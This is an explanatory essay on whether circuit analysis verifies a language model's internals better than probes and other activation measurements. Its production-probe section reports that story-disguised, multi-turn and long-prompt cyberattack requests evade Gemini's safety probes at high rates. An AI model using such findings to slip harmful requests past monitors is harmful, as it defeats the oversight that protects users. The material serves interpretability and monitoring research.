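# Whether identifying circuits verifies a neural network's internals better than measuring its activations

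## What does it mean to verify a model's internals?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. Developers design the training process, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that they do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do. Interpretability research tries to work out those mechanisms. Part of this work is verifying a network's internals, which means checking whether a particular claim about what happens between input and output is true.

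*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, in which a chatbot refuses a request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on something that only tends to accompany toxic text, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The two can look identical on familiar prompts, but the first is much more likely to keep working correctly on new ones.

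Researchers check claims about a model's internals in three ways. They collect output statistics, such as the model's accuracy or the probabilities it assigns to words. They read activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes an input. Or they identify a circuit, the connected set of parts that carries out a particular behaviour. Does identifying the circuit behind a behaviour verify a model's internals better than measuring its outputs or activations? And can any of these methods provide evidence about behaviour that nobody has thought to look for?

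### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind current chatbots. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, then turns the last token's vector into a score for every token that could come next.

The layers communicate in an unusually simple way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each token's position as a *residual stream*, a running sum that every part of the model reads from and adds to. Leaving aside some rescaling between layers, the stream at the end is a plain sum:

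final stream = token vector + attention output of layer 1 + MLP output of layer 1 + attention output of layer 2 + …

We can ask what a single part of a model contributed, and what the model would have done without it. Answering this usually requires an experiment, because removing one part also changes the input to every later layer.

Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. One set of a head's weights determines how much each position draws on the positions before it, and another set determines what the head copies across. Each layer also contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers between the two matrices are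 the neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions.

The weights are the entries of all these matrices, and once training stops they are the same for every input. The model uses them to compute its activations, which differ from one input to the next.

A circuit is a subgraph of this computation. Its nodes are parts such as heads and MLPs, and its edges are the routes by which one part's output reaches another. In a well-known example, two attention heads let a small transformer predict C after the text A B C A B. The first head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position holding C also carries information about B. The second head, at the final B, uses that information to locate C and raises C's score. Neither head could do this alone, and a description of the circuit has to include the link between them.

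Elhage and colleagues point out that information written to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. But a single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands. This matters for verification because a model can carry information that nothing downstream reads.

### Four claims a check might support

Suppose someone wants to verify how a chatbot refuses harmful requests. From weakest to strongest, they might try to establish that:

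1. information about harmfulness is present in the activations;
2. the model uses that information when it refuses;
3. the model reaches the refusal by a stated algorithm;
4. nothing else in the model produces refusals.

The first two differ as correlation differs from cause. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, work through this same example using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which ranks questions about association lowest, then questions about intervention, then questions about what would have happened in a particular case. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening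 at that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals).

Mueller and colleagues give the usual measure of such an intervention, the indirect effect. Researchers record an output score, such as the probability of a refusal, on a normal run, then record it again on the same input with one internal value forced to something else. The difference between the two scores is that value's indirect effect on that input.

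Testing the third claim requires first writing the algorithm down. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. To test this, researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activations at the supposed location with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The match has to hold for every pair of inputs, and a similar test has to succeed for the location that stores z. Even single-digit inputs give a million ordered pairs, and a language model has far more possible inputs, so researchers can only test a sample.

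A network can give the correct answer on every possible input and still fail this test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes two true-or-false inputs and gets all four combinations right. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, which allows 32 swaps of the kind just described. In six of them, the network's output differs from the algorithm's, so the two match on only 81.25% of swaps.

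The fourth claim concerns everything outside the part that somebody has studied, so it is much harder to support. Joshi and colleagues stress that a successful patch (copying an activation from one run into another and seeing the output change) shows one way to change the behaviour. Other pathways may have the same effect. The fourth claim also does not strictly include the third, because one could in principle show that every refusal passes through a single layer without knowing what that layer computes.

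Output statistics do not directly test any of the four claims. They can refute a proposed algorithm if it predicts answers that the model doesn't give, but two models with identical input–output behaviour may run entirely different computations, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes. The same survey notes that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Researchers use activation readings to test the first claim, and their standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. They use circuit work to test the second and third, and often describe it in language that suggests the fourth.

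Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. One common pattern was to describe patching results as "the circuit". The count is hard to pin down because it depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. Even so, the gap is a reason to check which claim the experiments behind any circuit result support.

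### A network with two hidden units

A very small network illustrates the differences. It takes a number x and has two hidden units, h1 and h2, both equal to x. Its output is 1·h1 + 0·h2, which also equals x.

Nothing in the outputs distinguishes the units. A network that computed 0·h1 + 1·h2 would give the same answer for every x, and so would one that took half of each. Activations do not help either, as long as one only reads them, because x is there in both places. The difference appears once somebody intervenes:

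| Check, with x = 3 | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 3 |
| Error of a probe reading x from the unit | 0 | 0 |
| Output after setting the unit to zero | 0 | 3 |
| Output after copying in the unit's value from a run with x = 5 | 5 | 3 |

Ablation means removing a part's contribution, for example by setting a unit to zero. Ablating h1 has an indirect effect of 3 − 0 = 3, and ablating h2 has an indirect effect of 3 − 3 = 0. The circuit runs from x through h1 to the output. The first claim, that x is present, is true of both units, but the second is true only of h1.

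Real models can also contain something like h2. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a finding by Konrad and colleagues about a pretrained model that makes moral judgments. A linear probe can decode how a prompt frames the situation morally, but the framing lies almost at right angles to the direction the model uses to produce its judgment, and it has no measurable effect on the judgments. Someone who had only the probe might well conclude that the framing influenced the judgments.

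Ablation can also miss parts that matter. Suppose the output were instead the larger of h1 and h2, with x always positive. Zeroing either unit alone would change nothing, because the other would still produce the same output. Only zeroing both would send the output to zero. The model may therefore still use a part even if ablating that part has no effect. This is a serious problem for the fourth claim, because a large model has far too many combinations of parts to test them all.

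### Where activation methods end and circuits begin

The toy network exaggerates the contrast, since every row of the table comes from activations. The probe reads them, while ablation and patching overwrite one and record the output. Most circuit research also relies on activations. In the usual procedure, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, researchers choose a task and a dataset, treat the model as a graph whose nodes are activations, and find the relevant nodes and edges by patching. This adds a causal test and a map of connections to what a probe provides, but it uses the same source of data.

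Causal tests aren't exclusive to circuits. Barez and colleagues count a probe as mechanistic once somebody intervenes along the direction it has found. This experiment can support the claim that the model uses the information, even if nobody has traced a single connection. Conversely, Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a small number of active features, as correlational, even though circuit researchers now often use those features as nodes. It is therefore better to distinguish the two kinds of method by whether they trace connections. Circuit-level methods trace which connections produce the activations and which ones use them, while activation-level methods draw conclusions from activations without that tracing. Anyone comparing the two then has to ask whether a circuit's advantage comes from its connections or just from the intervention.

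A partial exception is circuit analysis that uses weights, which are a different source of data from activations. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. By multiplying weight matrices together, they could calculate how strongly one part's output feeds into another, or how a head moves scores from token to token. But they had much less success with MLPs, and called this a major weakness of the work.

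Connections can also expose a mistake that an intervention alone would hide. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) constructed a network to show such a mistake in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, and *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) writes that network out as a sum. It has three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3. The first and third equal the input x, and the second is always zero. The output is 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3, which also equals x. When x = 3 the units hold (3, 0, 3), and when x = 5 they hold (5, 0, 5).

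If we instead patch from the second run into the first along a direction that mixes h1 and h2 equally, rather than one unit at a time, the activations become (4, 1, 3) and the output becomes 2·1 + 3 = 5. By the patching test, this direction carries x perfectly. But h1 has no connection to the output, and h2 is zero on every real input. The patch changes the output by using the variation in h1 to activate h2. This is obvious from the weights, and also from ablation, since setting h1 and h2 to zero together leaves the output at 3.

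Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and report finding it in the MLP layers of a language model too. The reply disputes that description, arguing that such effects can still be meaningful, according to the summary in *Whose Effect Is It?*. An activation that no real input produces is not enough to discredit a result. No real input produces (4, 1, 3), but none produces (5, 3) in the two-unit network either, and the ordinary patch that leaves the units there gave the right answer.

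Both kinds of method also start from something a person has already defined. A probe needs labelled examples of a chosen concept, so it finds only what its builder was looking for. Sharkey and colleagues point out that circuit discovery likewise starts from a chosen task, and that the resulting circuit may approximate the model's average behaviour on the task's dataset well but describe individual examples badly.

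## What can activation measurements show?

To measure activations, researchers usually run a model on a set of inputs and save the vector it computes at some layer, for one or more tokens. How they analyze these vectors depends mainly on whether they already know which property they are looking for.

### Linear probes and distance scores

If they do know, and they have labelled examples, they can train a linear probe. It has one weight for each number in the activation h, plus a constant b, and it computes

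score = w·h + b

The term w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score to a probability. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the trained probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The activation (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, which converts to 98%. The activation (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which converts to 27%.

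During training, an optimiser adjusts w and b so that examples with the property get high probabilities and the others get low ones. The language model does not change. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on examples they kept out of training. To use the probe as an alarm, they also choose a threshold.

A probe needs examples both with and without the property, which is awkward if the worry is about something nobody has seen yet. A distance-based score needs only examples of normal operation. Researchers calculate the mean μ of the normal activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation is

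D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

This is the distance from the mean, rescaled by the usual variation. Suppose two independent numbers have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A departure of 5 from the mean gives a distance of 5 in the first number but only 0.5 in the second. A large distance means only that the activation is unusual compared with the reference data. A harmless question in a rare language might score higher than an attack, and misbehaviour already common in the reference data wouldn't stand out.

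### Did the model work it out, or did the probe?

A probe can be accurate because it has learned to compute the property from other information in the activation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much probes could learn this way. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. An activation usually reveals which word the model is processing, so a probe could do well by memorising each word's usual part of speech.

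To see how much a probe could memorise, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, then trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to compute random tags, so any success on this *control task* should come from the probe. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

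A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely affected its accuracy on the real tags and cut its accuracy on the random ones to 80.6%. The random tags also complicated comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real tags than its second, but the second gave clearly higher selectivity.

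Later researchers accepted the need for a baseline but questioned this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible probe for the control task is a pure memoriser, because a word like "love" always has the same tag there, while in real English it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although a separate test had suggested the opposite. The control is valid only if the probe alone accounts for success on random labels, which may not be true.

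Researchers still use this idea, usually with a control designed for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a given activation will succeed. Patches from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one).

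### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Even a perfectly selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information, as with the idle unit h2 in the two-unit network. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changed.

They used BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then projected the activations to remove the directions the probe used. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction step. Deleting directions can do damage whatever those directions encode, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

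BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal, because in this version of the experiment it could see the word it was predicting.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
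| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the baseline, yet removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, although six properties are too few to establish much.

BERT could still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, before the researchers removed them. When they hid the word from BERT, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT may have made slight use of this information. The procedure also leaves behind anything a linear probe can't read, and it can remove related information. To check for such unintended removal, Elazar and colleagues gave the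 labels back and retrained the final step. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for detailed parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations between words, so in the second case they had evidently removed something else too.

### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not need a labelled concept at the start. The motivation is a hypothesis that models represent many more features than an activation has dimensions, with only a few features active at a time. An SAE tries to recover them. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z, almost all zero, and its decoder adds up one direction d for each active feature:

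x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, with either a penalty for having many active features or a cap on their number. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on 2,304-dimensional activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, allowing between 80 and 320 active features at once.

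The features have no names at first, so researchers commonly show a language model some passages where a feature is most active and ask it to describe the feature. To score this description, they mark tokens in other passages and ask a language model which marks fit the description.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested these scores by replacing the weights of the Pythia language models with random numbers, which left networks that had learned nothing. Yet in many settings, SAEs trained on the random networks' activations produced features that scored about as well as those from the trained models. The two sets of scores overlapped for the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, and were further apart for the smaller ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed the model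 a fresh random vector for each token, so that the same word no longer had a consistent representation.

A random network still transmits information about its input. If a feature is active on one word, "active on this word" is an accurate description and earns a high score, whether or not the network has learned to do anything with the word. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features from later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety. They claim only that the average score doesn't show whether SAEs find anything extra in trained models.

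This agrees with what other researchers said at the time. An answer in the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* summarises replies from Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks and other interpretability researchers. As summarised, the replies defend SAEs better than the scores, because they accept the results as valid but attribute part of them to the scoring procedure.

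Korznikov and colleagues later found a related problem without randomising the language model. They fixed parts of the SAE at or near random values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and matched them at making targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). In a separate test, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four SAE designs recovered 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, although all of them explained 71% of the variance. The SAEs found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is a concern for anyone hoping that an SAE will reveal an unexpected behaviour, since such a behaviour may well be rare.

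### Asking a language model about activations

A more flexible approach is to train a language model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a prompt containing some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. After the copy's second layer, they add the activations from the original model at the placeholders, rescaled to match the size of what is already there:

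new activation = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where h is the copy's own activation, v is the one under study and ‖·‖ means length. They then train the copy to give the right answer. The roughly one million training examples include questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the place where an activation came from.

An oracle is in effect a very powerful probe, so Hewitt and Liang's worry applies more strongly. It might answer from its own knowledge or reconstruct the input text and reason about that. Karvonen and colleagues addressed this by training models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, which the oracles had not been trained on, then collecting activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. For the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and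 an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles therefore extracted something from the activations, though the open-weight models could answer over 80% of such questions when asked directly.

Oracles have also done well in audits of models with deliberately hidden behaviours. But they are often wrong, and because they weren't trained to express uncertainty, they tend to answer even when they have little evidence. They also don't explain how they reached an answer, so anyone relying on one has a second opaque model to check.

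### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads activations without labels or questions. It lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later in the text.

A change to the residual stream at a middle layer spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final stream, both at the same position and at later ones. For a very small change the effect is linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. The matrix varies with the prompt. The researchers, at Anthropic, averaged it over 1,000 prompts and over pairs of positions to obtain one matrix for each layer:

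J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at this layer, position t), with t′ at or after t

Gurnee and colleagues read an activation by multiplying it by the matrix J and converting the result to token scores, as the model does after its last layer. An older method, the logit lens, omits J and treats the middle-layer activation as if it were already final, which works less well in earlier layers. The tuned lens fits a linear map that predicts the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer, because it captures what usually accompanies an activation rather than what the activation causes.

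In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copied sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", though neither word was in the output.

They also tested whether the representations behind these readings affect the model's answers. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". Replacing the soccer direction with the rugby direction changed the answer to "Rugby". In a larger set of swaps, they divided the model's representation of each concept into a part that a few J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

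These tests concern what the model reports, which is what the lens is designed to measure. The model may use a concept for other purposes without the corresponding word appearing in the readout. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage written in the past tense, it used the correct tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. The word did appear when they asked the model when the events took place.

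The lens also covers only concepts with a single-token name, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to positions that corrupt the average. They got more reliable readings by grouping similar activations and largely discarding the groups that gave poor readings. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, reports reproducing several of the paper's findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, partly because nobody has good data on its false positives.

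### Probes in production

The best case for activation measurements is practical. A deployed model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only a small calculation. With labelled data, the probe's error rate is easy to measure. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis of computing requirements, finds that even the J-lens adds almost no computation to text generation when it monitors a small dictionary of words.

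In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. Their chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each prompt. Sending the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the model alone, though the error bars were wide.

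This required changes to the basic linear probe. The simplest way to score a prompt is to average the scores of its tokens, but this fails when a short attack sits inside a very long prompt. If 100 tokens score +5 and 900,000 score −1, the average is almost exactly −1. An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations. A MultiMax probe keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scores. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

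All the probes below were trained on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but not on long prompts. The last column covers attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories.

| Classifier | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
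| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The probes failed on long prompts largely because of how they combined tokens. A probe trained with attention weights but scored by its maximum over tokens missed none of the long attacks, so the signal must have been in the activations. But it also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, presumably because any one of hundreds of thousands of tokens could trigger a false alarm. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources.

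Disguised attacks were harder to detect, and the four probes in the table missed between 42% and 48% of them. Some other designs did better without many false alarms. One, produced by Google's AlphaEvolve automated search system, missed 28% and flagged only 1.7% of ordinary long prompts. Only two probes missed fewer than a fifth, and both raised far more false alarms. One of these missed 14% but flagged three-quarters of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues report an overall error rate of 2.6% for the selected probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This measure partly obscures the missed attacks because it counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily. That weighting is sensible for a product where attacks are very rare, but it means that 2.6% is not the share of attacks that get through.

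The probe can work as an alarm even if Gemini doesn't use the direction it reads, as long as the correlation holds on the prompts being monitored. Knowing the mechanism might help predict when the correlation will fail, but Kramár and colleagues could measure many of the failures directly because they had labelled examples of each kind of attack.

### Which claims these measurements support

A good probe with a suitable control supports the claim that the activations contain particular information. Barez and colleagues warn that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe has relied on spurious features instead. SAE features, oracle answers and J-lens readings can also suggest what information is present, but they need independent confirmation. If researchers then remove or swap the information and the model's behaviour changes as expected, they have evidence that the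 model uses it at that layer and on those inputs.

Activation measurements can also provide some evidence about the algorithm. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first identify France and then Paris. Gurnee and colleagues found that on questions like this, swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers changed the answer more effectively than swapping the final one, as one would expect if the model computes the country first. On some prompts in Qwen, however, the reviewer found both swaps about equally effective. The reviewer also says that the lens finds variables rather than algorithms. Even a clear result would identify the intermediate value but not the heads and MLPs that turn France into Paris.

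Activation measurements do not show that nothing else in the model produces the behaviour. A probe covers one labelled property, an oracle answers only the questions it is asked, and SAEs tend to miss rare features. The part of an activation that the J-lens can express accounted for at most 10% of its variance, and the rest could produce the same behaviour in another way.

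## How are circuits found?

To learn which heads and MLPs turn "France" into "Paris", researchers need a map of the parts that could be involved and the connections between them. Even a small model has tens of thousands of connections, so they then need a way to pick out the few that matter.

### The computation graph

The map is a graph, usually with one node for each attention head, each MLP, the input and the output. Because the nodes share a residual stream, a node's input is the sum of all earlier nodes' outputs. The edge from node u to node v represents u's contribution to v's input.

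Researchers often treat each attention head as having three separate inputs, one each for its queries, keys and values. The match between a *query* at one position and the *keys* at earlier positions determines how strongly the head attends to, or draws on, each earlier position. The *values* determine what it copies. An earlier node can affect any of the three, so it has three edges to the head.

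Most of this research uses GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers, each containing 12 heads and an MLP. It has 32,491 edges, of which 31,320 lead into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model by current standards, has 386,713.

### Patching a single edge

The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers usually measure performance by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

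Patching also needs a corrupted prompt, similar to the clean one but with a different answer or none. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, changed the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The average logit difference was 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. To test the edge from u to v, a researcher would:

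1. run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every node's output;
2. run it on the clean prompt and record the logit difference;
3. run it on the clean prompt again, but give v the saved output of u instead of the current one;
4. subtract the logit difference in step 2 from the one in step 3.

If the logit difference falls from 3.8 to 3.0, the edge's effect is −0.8. If it rises, the edge was lowering the correct answer's logit relative to the incorrect answer's. In step 3, every other node still reads u's current output, whereas patching the node u would replace that output for all of them.

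The same procedure can patch many edges together. If k is 1 for an edge the researcher keeps and 0 for one they patch, then

input to v = sum over earlier nodes u of [k · (u's current output) + (1 − k) · (u's corrupted output)]

Keeping every edge gives the ordinary clean run, and patching every edge gives the corrupted run.

Patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts above call for a name, so the components that lead the model to predict a name rather than a word like "the" may behave similarly on both and show little effect when patched. A circuit for IOI therefore explains why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not everything it does to produce "Mary".

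### The original IOI circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this task. Over 100,000 sentences, the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Their corrupted prompts were sentences with three unrelated names.

They worked backwards from the output, using a method they called path patching. To measure a head's direct effect on a later part of the model, they replaced that head's output with its corrupted version and held all the other heads at their clean outputs, so the effect could travel through MLPs but not through other heads.

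Five heads had large direct effects on the output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.) The first three heads attended mainly to "Mary", so Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copied whichever name they attended to. To check this, they took the residual stream at a name's position and multiplied it by each head's weights, as if the head attended only there. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads *name movers*.

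They then looked for what made the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". By patching paths into the name movers' queries, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8. With those paths patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Patching the whole output of one of these heads would show that it matters, but patching only its path into the queries also shows that it works by changing where the name movers attend.

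These four heads could be passing on the name to avoid, or the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences that changed one or both. The results roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

where P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. With the original name and a reversed position, the formula predicts −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Position evidently mattered more than the name itself.

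Further steps back led to heads that detect the repetition of "John". The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repetition using the previous-token heads' output |
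| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring this information to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute more when the name movers are missing |

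Wang and colleagues were surprised that ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Backup heads had made up for the loss. They included the eight backups with the largest effects in the circuit and described the cutoff as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. It is unclear why the backups compensate, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned this because its training randomly disabled parts of the network.

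The table simplifies the circuit. Three of the duplicate-token and induction heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have only a blurred version of the expected attention pattern, and Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the induction heads produce a position signal. They also left the MLPs out of the circuit. Ablating any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them made the model unable to do the task.

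Still, the circuit led to the prediction that if the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of "John" instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do in these cases.

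### ACDC: testing edges one by one

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still chooses the task, the corrupted prompts, the type of node and a threshold τ. ACDC starts with the whole graph and works from the output towards the input. At each node, it patches the incoming edges one at a time. If patching an edge increases the distance between the output and the full model's output by less than τ, ACDC leaves that edge patched permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge.

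To measure how far the output has moved, ACDC usually uses the KL divergence

D = sum over tokens of p · log(p/q)

where p is the full model's probability for a token and q is the probability with the edges patched. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in a circuit that other researchers had found by hand. On IOI, it missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its measure, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds. Results also depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts.

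The order of testing can also affect which circuit is found. In the earlier example, the network outputs the larger of two equal units, so removing either one alone does not change the output. ACDC would remove whichever unit it tested first and then have to keep the other, leaving a working circuit with one unit. Scoring each unit separately in the intact network would be worse, because both would score zero and a researcher might discard both.

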